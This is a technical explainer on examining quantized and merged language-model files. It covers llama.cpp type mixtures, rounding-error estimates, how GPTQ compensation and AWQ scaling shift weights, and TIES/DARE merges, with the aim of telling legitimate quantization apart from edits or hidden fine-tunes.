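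At low bit widths, an importance matrix (imatrix) can determine whether a model works at all. Patodiya quantized Qwen2.5-Coder-3B to Q2_K with and without an imatrix, keeping the weights, software and tensor types fixed. Perplexity was 66,391 without an imatrix and 14.4 with one calibrated on Wikipedia text, compared with 11.5 at 16 bits. Calibrating on Python code instead gave 14.9. The imatrix matters less at 4 bits, where the uncalibrated file from Ollama's library scored 12.1.

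Two people can quantize the same weights to the same type and get different scales and codes throughout because they used different sample text. Of Liu and Tsai's 198 files, 62 have metadata showing that the quantizer used an imatrix. The other 136 may also have been made with one, because llama.cpp has an option to leave that metadata out.

### The i-quants

The i-quants (types whose names begin with IQ) also work in blocks, but their values are unevenly spaced. IQ4_NL maps its 16 codes to a fixed list of values, which it multiplies by the block's scale. The gaps near zero, where most weights are, are about half as wide as the gaps at the ends. llama.cpp's IQ4_XS uses the same list with 256-weight superblocks and 6-bit scales, and takes 4.25 bits per weight. The 2-bit and 3-bit types encode each group of eight or four weights as an index into a table of permitted patterns. llama.cpp requires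 an imatrix to make the smallest of them.

An i-quant tensor therefore has no single step even within a block, so the half-step check above needs changing. For IQ4_NL and IQ4_XS, an examiner can use half the local gap between neighboring values instead. For the table-based types, changing one index can change several weights at once.

### Why Q4_K_M is not one bit width

Q4_K is a quantization type for a tensor, while Q4_K_M is a label for a file that uses a mixture of types. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation, files mix types because a good mixture has much lower error for only slightly more bits per weight.

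The rules for the mixture are in whisper.cpp's copy of *llama-quant.cpp*, a file from its sister project llama.cpp. In a Q4_K_M file for a Llama-style model, most matrices get Q4_K. The output head gets Q6_K, as do the attention value matrix and the "down" matrix at the end of the feed-forward part in some layers. These layers are the first eighth, the last eighth and every third one in between. In a model with 32 layers numbered from 0, they are layers 0 to 3, every third layer from 6 to 27, and layers 28 to 31, which is half of the total. The normalization vectors, the routers in mixture-of-experts models and several kinds of small matrix stay unquantized.

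Applying these rules to Llama 3.1 8B gives this breakdown:

| Tensors | Type | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Value and feed-forward down matrices in 16 of the 32 layers | Q6_K | 12.5% |
| Output head | Q6_K | 6.5% |
| All other matrices | Q4_K | 80.9% |
| Normalization vectors | F32 (float32) | 0.003% |

The average works out at 4.894 bits per weight, which agrees with the 4.8944 that llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation lists for this model.

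A label such as Q4_K_M does not determine the full quantization recipe, which includes the type chosen for each tensor and other settings, such as any imatrix. The `--pure` option turns off the standard mixture of types, and `--tensor-type` sets the type of any tensor by name. Publishers do change these types, and Liu and Tsai found Q4_K_M files in which 75 to 100 tensors had different types from the standard mixture.

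The standard mixtures also change between versions. llama.cpp's *Quantization imrovements [sic] for k_quants* gave Q4_K_S files Q6_K in the value and down matrices of the first two layers. The later rules use Q5_K and apply it to the first four layers of a 32-layer model. Patodiya found a similar change with Phi-3.5-mini. Ollama's Q2_K file stores 32 attention matrices as Q2_K, while current llama.cpp stores them as Q3_K, which raises the average from 2.96 to 3.16 bits per weight.

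A GGUF file's label sometimes names a quantization type that most of its tensors don't use. K-quants require row lengths that are multiples of 256, but the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model has rows of 896 weights. llama.cpp uses other types for tensors that don't fit, and Patodiya found that this model's "Q2_K" and "Q3_K" files actually use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight.

Some quantizers publish the mix of tensor types they use. The model card *Kimi K3 GGUF* on Hugging Face lists how many tensors use each type, and explains that the output head is in Q8_0 because errors there go straight into the model's token scores, with no later layer to average them out. Without such a card, an examiner can still read every tensor's type from the GGUF header.

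### How large the error should be

Suppose a weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between two storable values that are Δ apart. Rounding to the nearer one leaves an error $e$ spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with a mean square of

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2 \, de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}.$$

The root-mean-square error for a quantization step Δ is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Liu and Tsai measured a median step of 0.27σ for Q4_K, 0.13σ for Q5_K and 0.06σ for Q6_K.

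These step sizes are about what the algorithm should produce. Among 32 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the largest and smallest are on average 4.1σ apart. Dividing this range by 15 gives a step of 0.28σ for Q4_K, and dividing it by 31 gives 0.13σ for Q5_K. Q6_K divides the largest magnitude among 16 weights, about 2.1σ, by 32, which gives 0.065σ. Liu and Tsai did not report a step for Q8_0, but the same reasoning gives about 0.019σ.

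If a tensor's average weight is close to zero, the error as a fraction of σ is also the relative Frobenius error ε, and the cosine similarity is about 1 − ε²/2.

| Type | Median step | Estimated error | Estimated cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K | 0.27σ | 0.078σ | 0.997 |
| Q5_K | 0.13σ | 0.038σ | 0.9993 |
| Q6_K | 0.06σ | 0.017σ | 0.99985 |
| Q8_0 | 0.019σ (calculated) | 0.005σ | 0.99999 |

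The last two columns are estimates that assume rounding errors are evenly spread and every block has the median step. Large steps contribute disproportionately to a mean square, so a tensor with very uneven blocks should have a larger error than the table suggests. The scale search lowers the error. In the hand-worked block, the error was 0.0012, compared with 0.0015 from the formula, though eight weights are much easier to fit than 32. The steps also come from one model, and others may differ somewhat.

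If σ is similar in all the tensors, the mixture in the previous table implies an error of about 7% and a cosine of 0.9975 for a whole Q4_K_M file of Llama 3.1 8B. This cosine is close to the 0.998 that Bin Adil and Aamir measured for a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B.

By these estimates, rounding can also hide a fine-tune. In the Llama-2-7B fine-tune that the tool mistook for a re-encoding, training moved the weights about as far as rounding to Q6_K does, and about a quarter as far as rounding to Q4_K. The total size of the difference from the base model is therefore not enough to reveal such a fine-tune in a 4-bit file.

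### Where the error is diffuse and where it is not

Rounding moves a weight up or down depending on where it lies between two storable values, which has almost nothing to do with the weight's role in the model. The errors therefore spread over the whole tensor and have little shared direction. In a 4,096 × 4,096 tensor, the cosine between the rounding error and any pattern fixed in advance is typically around 1/4,096, or 0.0002, so a concentrated change can stand out from a much larger rounding error.

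A very large weight is one cause of larger error, because it stretches the range of its whole sub-block. If the weights have a standard deviation σ of 0.02 and a sub-block contains a weight of 0.5, the Q4_K step there is about 0.036 instead of the usual 0.0054. The other 31 weights are then rounded to only two or three storable values, and their typical error is about half of σ, nearly seven times the usual amount. The error also rises slightly in the other seven sub-blocks, because their scales are now small multiples of a coarse shared number and are rounded less accurately.

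Outliers of this kind can line up across rows. Sub-blocks run along the rows of a tensor, so if one input column has large weights in many rows, the group of 32 columns containing it gets coarse steps in those rows. The error then forms a vertical stripe that could easily be mistaken for an edit to one part of the matrix. However, the stripe is exactly 32 columns wide (16 in Q6_K) and starts at a multiple of its width, and there is no reason to expect that of an edit. Dividing each error by its own block's step, rather than by σ, removes the stripe. An imatrix also makes errors uneven across columns, smaller where activations are large, and dividing by the step does not remove that unevenness.

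Liu and Tsai found that 0.43% of the Q4_K weights in their model are at the other extreme, in blocks with scales so small that a full step is less than 0.1σ. The rounding error in these blocks is under 0.03σ, and changing a weight's code changes its value correspondingly less. Tensors that llama.cpp leaves unquantized have no quantization error.

### Mixtures that look like edits

The mixture of quantization types produces the most misleading error pattern. In a 32-layer Q4_K_M file, the feed-forward down matrices should have errors of about 7.8% in layers 4, 5, 7 and 8, but about 1.7% in layers 6 and 9. Someone who expects the same 4-bit rounding everywhere could mistake these more than fourfold differences between some neighbouring layers for deliberate changes to particular layers.

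A quantizer's private recipe can make this worse, because the jumps no longer follow the standard rule. If a quantizer saves space by storing a few matrices in Q3_K, their error should be roughly 0.15σ (by the same bell-curve reasoning) instead of 0.078σ. An examiner who assumed Q4_K would find an apparent extra change of about 0.13σ in those matrices, far more than many fine-tunes produce.

Reading each tensor's quantization type from the GGUF header resolves most of these cases. The examiner should compare each tensor's error with the estimate for its type, and look for layers whose error is unusual compared with others of the same type.

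The header can still be misleading if someone has quantized a file that was already quantized. llama.cpp allows this only with an explicit option, and its documentation warns of a severe loss of quality. A Q8_0 tensor made from a Q4_K one has the error of both, about 0.078σ, or some 15 times what Q8_0 alone should leave, even if nobody has edited the weights. Requantization is recognizable because the dequantized weights in each block of 32 cluster around at most 16 evenly spaced values, whereas weights quantized directly from a 16-bit source would be spread over many more of Q8_0's 255 levels.

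## GPTQ and AWQ: rounding guided by calibration data

Calibration data affects only the choice of scales in a k-quant, and each weight then gets the nearest code. GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods for making 4-bit files that run on graphics processors, use calibration data to change the weights themselves before rounding. GPTQ shifts weights so that their errors partly cancel in the layer's output. AWQ multiplies whole columns of a matrix by constants and divides the same constants out elsewhere in the model. With either method, a file that really was quantized from the base model can contain weights more than half a step from the original, so the half-step check for Q4_K can't be applied unchanged.

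### How GPTQ compensates for rounding

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, quantize one layer at a time. Let $W$ be the layer's weight matrix, with one column per input. Let $X$ hold the inputs that reach the layer when the model reads the calibration text, with one column per token. GPTQ looks for a quantized matrix $\hat{W}$ that makes

$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. This is the squared change in the layer's output on that text. The method uses the text only through the matrix $H = 2XX^\top$. The diagonal entries of $H$ measure how large each input is, which is the same information that an imatrix contains. The other entries measure how strongly pairs of inputs rise and fall together, which llama.cpp's quantizer ignores.

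The algorithm has four steps:

1. It computes $H$ and adds 1% of the average diagonal entry to every diagonal entry, so that inverting the matrix is numerically stable. This is called damping.
2. It rounds the first column of $W$ to the nearest storable values.
3. In each row, it shifts the weights that it has not yet rounded, to cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible. If $q$ is the column it has just rounded and $F$ is the set of columns not rounded before this step, the shift is
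$$\delta_F = -\frac{w_q - \mathrm{quant}(w_q)}{[H_F^{-1}]_{qq}} \, (H_F^{-1})_{:,q}.$$
4. It rounds the next column, starting from the shifted values, and continues until no columns are left.

As *SchurQuant* (2026) points out, GPTQ still rounds each weight to the nearest value, and the calibration data affects the result only through the shifts. These shifts make a large difference to quality. When Frantar and colleagues quantized OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, to 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 8.34 to 8.37 with GPTQ and to 10.54 with plain rounding. They calibrated GPTQ on 128 excerpts of web text, each 2,048 tokens long.

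### Two weights by hand

Suppose a row has two weights, 0.034 and 0.052, and the step is 0.01. The two inputs are equally large and usually rise and fall together, so that, up to a constant factor,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.03, an error of −0.004. Since the second input is nearly a copy of the first, raising the second weight can make up for most of this error. The formula gives a shift of 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.0036. This raises the second weight from 0.052 to 0.0556, which rounds to 0.06. The second weight ends up 0.008 from its original value, or 0.8 of a step, even though the storable value 0.05 was only 0.002 away.

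| Method | Stored weights | Errors | Squared weight error (×10⁻⁶) | Squared output error (×10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 0.03, 0.05 | −0.004, −0.002 | 20 | 34.4 |
| GPTQ | 0.03, 0.06 | −0.004, +0.008 | 80 | 22.4 |

The output error in the last column is $e^\top H e$, where $e$ is the list of errors. GPTQ's weights are twice as far from the originals, but its squared output error is 35% lower. A genuine GPTQ file can therefore fail a test that requires every weight to be within half a step of its original value.

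A correct version of the test exists, but it requires $H$. In the form of the algorithm given by Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, the final error of a row is

$$\hat{w} - w = L\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ lists the error made at each rounding, measured from the shifted weight, and $L$ is a triangular matrix computed from $H^{-1}$. No entry of $\varepsilon$ can exceed half a step unless the shifted weight is outside the range of storable values. An examiner who has $H$ can compute $L^{-1}(\hat{w} - w)$ and apply the half-step check to its entries. In the example the entries are −0.004 and 0.0044, both within the limit of 0.005.

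The same formula shows that GPTQ's errors are correlated. If the entries of $\varepsilon$ are independent and evenly spread, the errors of the two weights in the example have a correlation of −0.67. All rows share the same $H$, so this pattern repeats across thousands of them. The largest singular values of the weight difference can therefore be well above what independent errors would produce, unlike the diffuse noise that Q4_K leaves. An examiner who took a large singular value as a sign of low-rank fine-tuning could wrongly accuse an honest quantizer of fine-tuning the model.

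### The link to Babai's algorithm, and how far a weight can move

Frantar and colleagues presented GPTQ as a series of algebraic updates, without a guarantee on the total error. Two independent papers from 2025, one by Chen and colleagues and the other Birnick's *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization*, supplied that guarantee. Both proved that GPTQ is the same as an algorithm László Babai published in 1986, apart from the order in which it processes the columns.

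Babai's algorithm looks for the point in a regular grid that is closest to a target point. Here the target is the layer's original output on the calibration text, treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the grid consists of the outputs that storable weights can produce. The grid is slanted because the inputs are correlated. Finding the closest grid point is computationally hard in general, so Babai's algorithm approximates it by dividing the grid into parallel planes, picking the plane nearest the target, and repeating the process inside that plane with one dimension fewer. Picking a plane corresponds to rounding one weight in GPTQ, and moving the target point onto that plane corresponds to shifting the remaining weights.

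This gives an upper limit on a row's squared output error, as long as no weight leaves the storable range:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_j d_j \Delta_j^2.$$

$\Delta_j$ is the step for weight $j$, and $d_j$ is the part of input $j$'s squared size that the inputs rounded after it cannot reproduce. In the example, $d_1$ is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and $d_2$ is 1, so the limit is 29.8 in the table's units. GPTQ's error of 22.4 is below the limit, and plain rounding's 34.4 is above it. Chen and colleagues also show that the expected error is a third of the limit if the steps are small. A real tensor has millions of weights, so its total error should be close to the expected error. An examiner with the right $H$ can therefore compare the measured output error with a fairly precise prediction.

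The limits on the weights themselves are much looser. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) bound the distance between the original and quantized weights in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*. With the usual 1% damping, their formula allows a root-mean-square error of about five steps per weight, compared with half a step for plain rounding. They expect that in most practical cases the largest error in any one weight, measured in steps, does not grow with row length, but they construct cases where it grows with the square root of row length. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) analyzes a simplified GPTQ that rounds the weights in two groups. In that version, compensation moves a weight by at most one step, and rounding moves it by at most another half step. None of these results gives an examiner a cutoff like the half step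 for Q4_K.

Shifts can also push a weight past the largest storable value. GPTQ then clips the weight to that value, and *OptRot* (2025) notes that the resulting error can be large. The limit on output error no longer holds for that row. Chen and colleagues expect essentially no clipping in 4-bit floating-point formats such as MXFP4 and NVFP4, whose scales fit the weights closely because each scale covers a small group.

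### Group size and column order

The original GPTQ experiments mostly used one scale per row. Many files now use a group size of 128, so every 128 weights in a row share a scale and a zero point (the code that stands for zero). This adds about 0.15 bits per weight. The step for a 4-bit group of 128 should be about 0.35σ, by the same bell-curve reasoning that gave 0.28σ for Q4_K. Plain rounding would then leave an error of 0.10σ and a cosine of about 0.995. Compensation adds to the error, and with inputs as correlated as those in the example, it would raise the mean squared weight error by about 40%.

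Frantar and colleagues set each group's scale when the algorithm reaches that group, using the shifted weights. An examiner therefore cannot recompute most of the scales from the base model alone. Only the group that GPTQ rounds first still has its original weights when its scale is set. (Some tools offer the option of fixing all the scales in advance.)

GPTQ's result also depends on the order in which it quantizes the columns. With activation ordering, often called act-order or `desc_act`, it starts with the columns whose inputs are largest, while many other weights can still compensate for the error. Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical justification for this. The matrix $L$ depends on the order, so the corrected half-step check needs the order GPTQ used. A group may also consist of columns scattered across the matrix, in which case the file includes an array, usually named `g_idx`,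 with each column's group number. A program that ignores this array multiplies codes by the wrong scales, and the resulting errors could look like tampering throughout the tensor.

GPTQ files usually come with a configuration file that gives the bit width, group size, damping and column order but often doesn't identify the calibration text.

GPTQ changes only the matrices it quantizes, so a GPTQ checkpoint's normalization vectors should match the base model's exactly, apart from any change of 16-bit format. Checking this requires no calibration data.

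### How AWQ moves scale from one tensor to another

AWQ is based on the observation that a small share of a matrix's input channels matters far more than the rest. (Each channel is one input to the matrix and corresponds to one column.) *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that quantizing OPT-6.7B to 3 bits by plain rounding raised its perplexity from 10.86 at 16 bits to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of channels with the largest activations at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39. Keeping the channels with the largest weights instead hardly helped.

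Mixing number formats inside a matrix is slow on real hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels another way. It multiplies column $j$ of the matrix by a factor $s_j$ before rounding, and divides input $j$ by the same factor:

$$w_j x_j = (w_j s_j) \cdot \frac{x_j}{s_j}.$$

Scaling up one weight seldom changes the largest weight in its group, so the step usually stays the same and rounding adds an error of about the same size as before. Dividing the input by $s_j$ then shrinks the error's effect. When Lin and colleagues doubled the weights in the top 1% of channels, perplexity fell to 11.92. A factor of 4 gave a slightly worse perplexity of 12.36, because the enlarged weights more often increased the step for the rest of their group.

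The full AWQ method gives every channel a factor, $s_j = a_j^{\alpha}$, where $a_j$ is the average magnitude of the channel's activations on the calibration text. AWQ tries different values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one that gives the smallest output error.

To avoid extra work when the model runs, AWQ folds the division into whatever produces the inputs. The mapping for Llama models in the documentation of vLLM has four pairs:

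| Divided by s | Multiplied by s |
|---|---|
| Normalization before attention | Columns of the query, key and value matrices |
| Rows of the value matrix | Columns of the attention output matrix |
| Normalization before the feed-forward part | Columns of the gate and up matrices |
| Rows of the up matrix | Columns of the down matrix |

AWQ can rescale the columns of the value and up matrices by one set of factors, which it offsets in the preceding normalization layer, and their rows by another, which it offsets in the following matrix.

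### What naive subtraction shows

In this example, a normalization vector with four channels feeds one row of a matrix. The step is 0.01, and AWQ scales only the second channel, by a factor of 2.

| Channel | Normalization weight: base → AWQ | Matrix weight: base → AWQ | Product: base → AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.031 → 0.03 | 0.0155 → 0.0150 |
| 2 | 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.0145 → 0.03 | 0.0116 → 0.0120 |
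| 3 | 0.50 → 0.50 | −0.052 → −0.05 | −0.0260 → −0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.022 → 0.02 | 0.0088 → 0.0080 |

An examiner who subtracted the checkpoints tensor by tensor would find a relative error of 35% in the normalization vector and 24% in the matrix row. The relative error of their products, which determine what the model does, is only 4.3%. Scaling made channel 2 more accurate. Plain rounding would have stored 0.01 instead of 0.0145, an error of 31%, while the AWQ product is off by 3%.

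In a real matrix, the factor applies to a whole column, so the naive difference shows that thousands of weights in that column have grown or shrunk by the same proportion. If a few channels have much larger factors than the rest, most of the difference is in their columns, and it looks low-rank, like the change from a LoRA fine-tune.

AWQ also rescales some normalization vectors, so comparing them with the base model's is not a reliable check. A mismatch is strong evidence of a different parent in an ordinary GGUF file, but it is normal in an AWQ file. The comparison should use tensors that AWQ does not rescale. In a Llama model, the mapping leaves out the final normalization vector, the embedding table and the output head, so these should still match.

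Other kinds of file can also contain AWQ scaling. AutoAWQ, for years a standard tool for making AWQ files, has an export setting that skips the final quantization step (the package host Gemfury has a copy of the code). Another program, such as llama.cpp, can then quantize the rescaled weights, producing a GGUF file whose normalization vectors differ from the base model's. AutoAWQ's successor, LLM Compressor, can rescale a layer the user has told it not to quantize, so a 16-bit tensor in its output may differ from the base model's by far more than format conversion would cause.

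### Estimating the factors and undoing them

The factors are not secret. An examiner who has the base model can recover them without any calibration data.

1. For a matrix fed by a normalization vector, divide the base model's normalization weights by the file's, $s_j = g_j^{\text{base}} / g_j^{\text{file}}$. For Google's Gemma models, add 1 to every normalization weight first. AutoAWQ's scaling code, also on Gemfury, handles Gemma separately because its normalization multiplies by one plus the stored weight.
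2. Dequantize the matrices that this vector feeds and divide column $j$ by $s_j$.
3. For a pair of matrices, such as up and down, estimate each factor from the second matrix. If $w_j$ is column $j$ in the base model and $\hat{w}_j$ is the same column in the file, the least-squares estimate is $s_j = \langle \hat{w}_j, w_j \rangle / \lVert w_j \rVert^2$. Then multiply row $j$ of the first matrix by $s_j$.
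4. Check that the factors agree wherever AWQ used them. The query, key and value matrices should all give the same $s_j$ as the normalization vector that feeds them.
5. Compare the restored weights with the base model. The step in column $j$ is now $\Delta / s_j$, so the half-step limit is $\Delta / (2s_j)$.

In the example, step 1 gives 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 for the second channel. Dividing 0.03 by 2 gives 0.015, which differs from the original by 0.0005, well within the limit of 0.0025.

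These estimates should be accurate enough. Rounding a normalization weight to float16 changes it by at most 0.05%, except for values very close to zero. Step 3 estimates a column's factor to within about 0.2% if the column has 4,096 weights with independent rounding errors of 10%. In models with fewer value heads than query heads, the value matrix and the attention output matrix don't match in size, so a tool may leave that pair unscaled, in which case all its factors are 1.

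The agreement in step 4 distinguishes AWQ's rescaling from an edit to the model. AWQ chooses one scaling factor per channel, and that factor has to appear in several tensors. If someone has changed a normalization vector without changing the matrices after it, the factors disagree and the model's behavior has changed.

After scaling, AWQ also clips weights. AutoAWQ searches for a maximum magnitude for each group and reduces any larger weight to that magnitude before rounding. This makes the step smaller for the other weights in the group. If the largest scaled weight is 0.060 and the maximum is 0.048, the weight moves by 0.012, which is almost two 4-bit steps. Clipped weights are easy to recognize because they have the lowest or highest code in their group and have moved toward zero. Clipping does not explain why a weight with a code in the middle of the range would fail the half-step check.

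One such explanation is that the quantizer combined the two methods. In vLLM's *llmcompressor.modifiers.transform*, the AWQ component only rescales the weights, so the user has to pair it with another component that rounds them. If that component uses GPTQ, it applies compensation to the scaled weights, and the examiner has to undo the scaling factors before using the GPTQ version of the check.

AWQ's column factors are the simplest of a large family of transforms that change a model's weights before rounding without changing its function. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) classifies 43 such methods. Some rotate the weights, which mixes all the channels, so column-by-column factors cannot undo the rotation. Jokar found that, among developers' own 4-bit releases, recent large mixture-of-experts models used no such transform on their weights, while some other releases used AWQ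 or a rotation.

### Plain and activation-weighted differences

The plain squared difference for a row is $e^\top e$, and the weighted one is $e^\top H e$. Harmless errors from GPTQ are small in the weighted difference but can be large in the plain one. In the two-weight example, GPTQ's plain difference is four times that of ordinary rounding, but its weighted difference is smaller.

*Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) gives an example of the same reversal from image models. One small group of weights has large rounding errors that add up to zero, with a total squared error of 0.50 in units of the squared step. Another has nine errors of +0.1, with a total squared error of 0.09. If all the inputs are equal, the large errors have no effect on the output, while the small ones add up to 0.9 of a step.

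For AWQ, weighting by $H$ helps only after the examiner has undone the scaling factors, because $H$ describes the inputs to the original layer and the rescaled layer receives different ones. The weighted and unweighted measures are then both small, and the weighted one is relatively smaller because AWQ puts the least error in the columns with the largest activations.

An examiner without the quantizer's calibration data has to compute $H$ from some other text. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the consequences. The expected squared output error on new text equals the average on the calibration text plus

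$$(\hat{w} - w)^\top (C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{cal}}) (\hat{w} - w),$$

where each $C$ contains the average products of pairs of inputs on the text in question. The extra term depends on how much the two texts differ and on how far the weights have moved, which makes it a bigger problem for GPTQ than for plain rounding.

A moderate mismatch between the examiner's text and the original calibration text changes both results in the two-weight example. If the examiner's text gives an off-diagonal entry of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the GPTQ row's squared output error becomes 35.2, above plain rounding's 31.2. The corrected half-step check also fails, because it gives 0.0052 for the second weight, just over the limit of 0.005. The check can therefore only be statistical when the examiner uses substitute text. An examiner would expect some correctly quantized weights to exceed the limit slightly, and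 would look for ones that exceed it by a lot.

The errors may contain some of the missing information. All rows share the same $L$, so an examiner could try to estimate it from how errors in different columns vary together across thousands of rows. This should work best for matrices with many more rows than columns, but it would need testing on files known to be genuine before anyone relied on it.

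Even with the right data, weighting can hide a change that affects only unusual inputs, because an $H$ computed from ordinary text gives that change little weight. A small weighted difference is therefore evidence that the model behaves normally on similar text, but only weak evidence about other text. It makes sense to report both the weighted and unweighted differences.

AWQ is easier to examine than GPTQ because undoing its factors requires only the base model. Calibration data is needed only to judge whether AWQ would have chosen those factors. Applying the published formula may not be enough for that judgment, because the current version of vLLM by default uses the weights as well as the activations to set the factors.

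### What tools can do now

Tools for checking GPTQ and AWQ files are less developed than those for GGUF. Bin Adil and Aamir's lineage scanner dequantizes GGUF blocks before comparing them with a candidate parent, but it abstains on packed GPTQ and AWQ tensors. This is reasonable for a tool designed to avoid false accusations, since a scanner that unpacked an AWQ file without undoing AWQ's scaling factors would report large differences in almost every layer.

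Exact rebuilding of these files is largely untested, since Liu and Tsai measured it only for GGUF. It is probably harder for GPTQ because small numerical differences spread further. In a k-quant, a tiny difference can change the scales of one superblock but has no effect outside it. In GPTQ, a weight that falls on the other side of a rounding boundary changes the shifts of all the later weights in its row. In the example, the second weight rounds to 0.06 only if the off-diagonal entry of $H$ is at least 0.75. GPTQ also computes the inputs for each part of the model by running the calibration text through the parts it has already quantized, so a difference in an early layer affects $H$ for every later layer.

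vLLM's *AutoAWQ* page reports more than 6,500 AWQ models on Hugging Face and notes that the AutoAWQ library is deprecated. The library's final notice, which a user reprinted in the forum thread *A bit of frustration with Quantization*, gives the last tested configuration as PyTorch 2.6.0 and Hugging Face Transformers 4.51.3. Anyone rebuilding an old AWQ file would probably need software from that period, and would still need the original calibration text.

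Newer methods based on GPTQ make a file's label less informative. Two of them, QEP and Qronos, also correct for errors from earlier quantized layers. They aim to reproduce the original layer's output on the original inputs, even though the quantized layer receives slightly different inputs. Birnick shows that this amounts to running GPTQ on adjusted weights instead of the base model's. For such a file, the corrected half-step check has to start from the adjusted weights, and computing them requires the layer's inputs in both the original and the quantized model.

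## Model merging: TIES, DARE and recovering the recipe

A merged model has several parents, and its weights can legitimately differ from all of them, so an examiner can't check each weight against a single original as with a quantized file. The examiner needs the merge recipe, which consists of the parent models, the merging method and the mixture weights (how much each parent contributes). Some publishers list the recipe on the model's page. If they don't, an examiner who can guess the parents can often estimate the mixture weights from the files.

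Mergekit, from the company Arcee, is a popular program for merging models. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had helped people merge thousands of models. Users write each recipe as a short configuration file that other people can rerun. Arcee's *mergekit* page now lists 15 kinds of merge.

### Linear merging, task arithmetic and slerp

Linear merging is a weighted average. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the same tensor in two parents, the merged tensor is

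$$W = \alpha_1 W_1 + \alpha_2 W_2,$$

where the mixture weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ add up to 1.

Task arithmetic combines the changes that fine-tuning made. A parent's task vector is its weights minus those of the base model, $\tau_i = W_i - B$. The merged tensor is the base plus a multiple of each task vector:

$$W = B + \lambda_1 \tau_1 + \lambda_2 \tau_2.$$

This is also a weighted sum of whole models, in which the base has a weight of $1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2$. That weight is 0.2 when both multiples are 0.4, and −1 when both are 1.

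Slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between two parents instead of a straight line. If θ is the angle between the two tensors and $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the merged tensor is

$$W = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, W_1 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, W_2.$$

Bin Adil and Aamir report a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more between fine-tunes of the same base, so the arc slerp follows between them is almost straight. At 0.99, a halfway slerp multiplies each parent's weights by 0.5013, compared with 0.5 in a linear average, so an examiner can usually treat slerp as linear.

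In the configuration file for a slerp merge, `base_model` is normally one of the fine-tuned parents. According to Arcee, users have to set this field to one of the two models being merged, and $t = 0$ returns that model. An examiner who took the field name literally would subtract a parent instead of the original release.

Passthrough merges, or "frankenmerges", stack layers copied from different models without blending their weights. Goliath-120b is a popular example. These merges should be the easiest to check, because every tensor ought to match one in a parent exactly, apart from any change of number format.

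### TIES and DARE on six weights

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, argue that averaging loses information in two ways. If one parent changed a weight a lot and the other barely touched it, averaging halves the change that mattered. If the parents moved the weight in opposite directions, their changes partly cancel. TIES tries to avoid both problems in three steps:

1. Trim. In each parent's task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. The default is to keep the top 20%.
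2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the changes that are left. The sign of the total decides whether the merged weight will go up or down.
3. Merge. Average the remaining changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros and changes in the other direction.

TIES multiplies the resulting merged task vector by a constant λ (1 by default) and adds it to the base model. Yadav and colleagues found that, across eleven fine-tuned models, keeping only the top 20% of changes gave about the same performance as keeping them all.

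*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale". DARE sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining changes by $1/(1-p)$. Another method, such as averaging or TIES, then combines the resulting task vectors. In mergekit's recipes, the "density" is the share of changes kept, or $1 - p$.

The table below shows two parents merged in three ways. All the numbers are changes from the base model, in thousandths. TIES keeps the three largest changes in each parent. DARE uses $p = 0.5$, and the random draw keeps weights 1, 4 and 6 in parent A and weights 1, 2 and 4 in parent B. DARE then doubles these changes and averages the two parents.

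| Weight | Parent A | Parent B | Average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 3 | +0.8 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| 5 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.3 |

The parents change weight 3 in opposite directions. Averaging gives a change of −0.3, while TIES keeps only B's change of −1.4. DARE happened to drop both changes, so weight 3 stays at its base value. Both changes survived at weights 1 and 4, so the DARE result there is twice the average.

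### What each merge can be mistaken for

A linear merge changes nearly every weight a little, much as full fine-tuning does. If both parents are rank-16 LoRA fine-tunes, the merged change in a tensor has rank at most 32, so it looks like a single LoRA fine-tune with a larger adapter.

TIES leaves many weights at exactly their base values. If two parents each keep the largest 20% of their changes and the positions are unrelated, 64% of the weights stay unchanged (0.8 × 0.8). The remaining changes are all fairly large because trimming removed the small ones. A histogram of every weight's difference from base would show a spike at zero, with a gap and then a hump on either side. An examiner who didn't know about TIES could think someone had picked out particular weights to edit.

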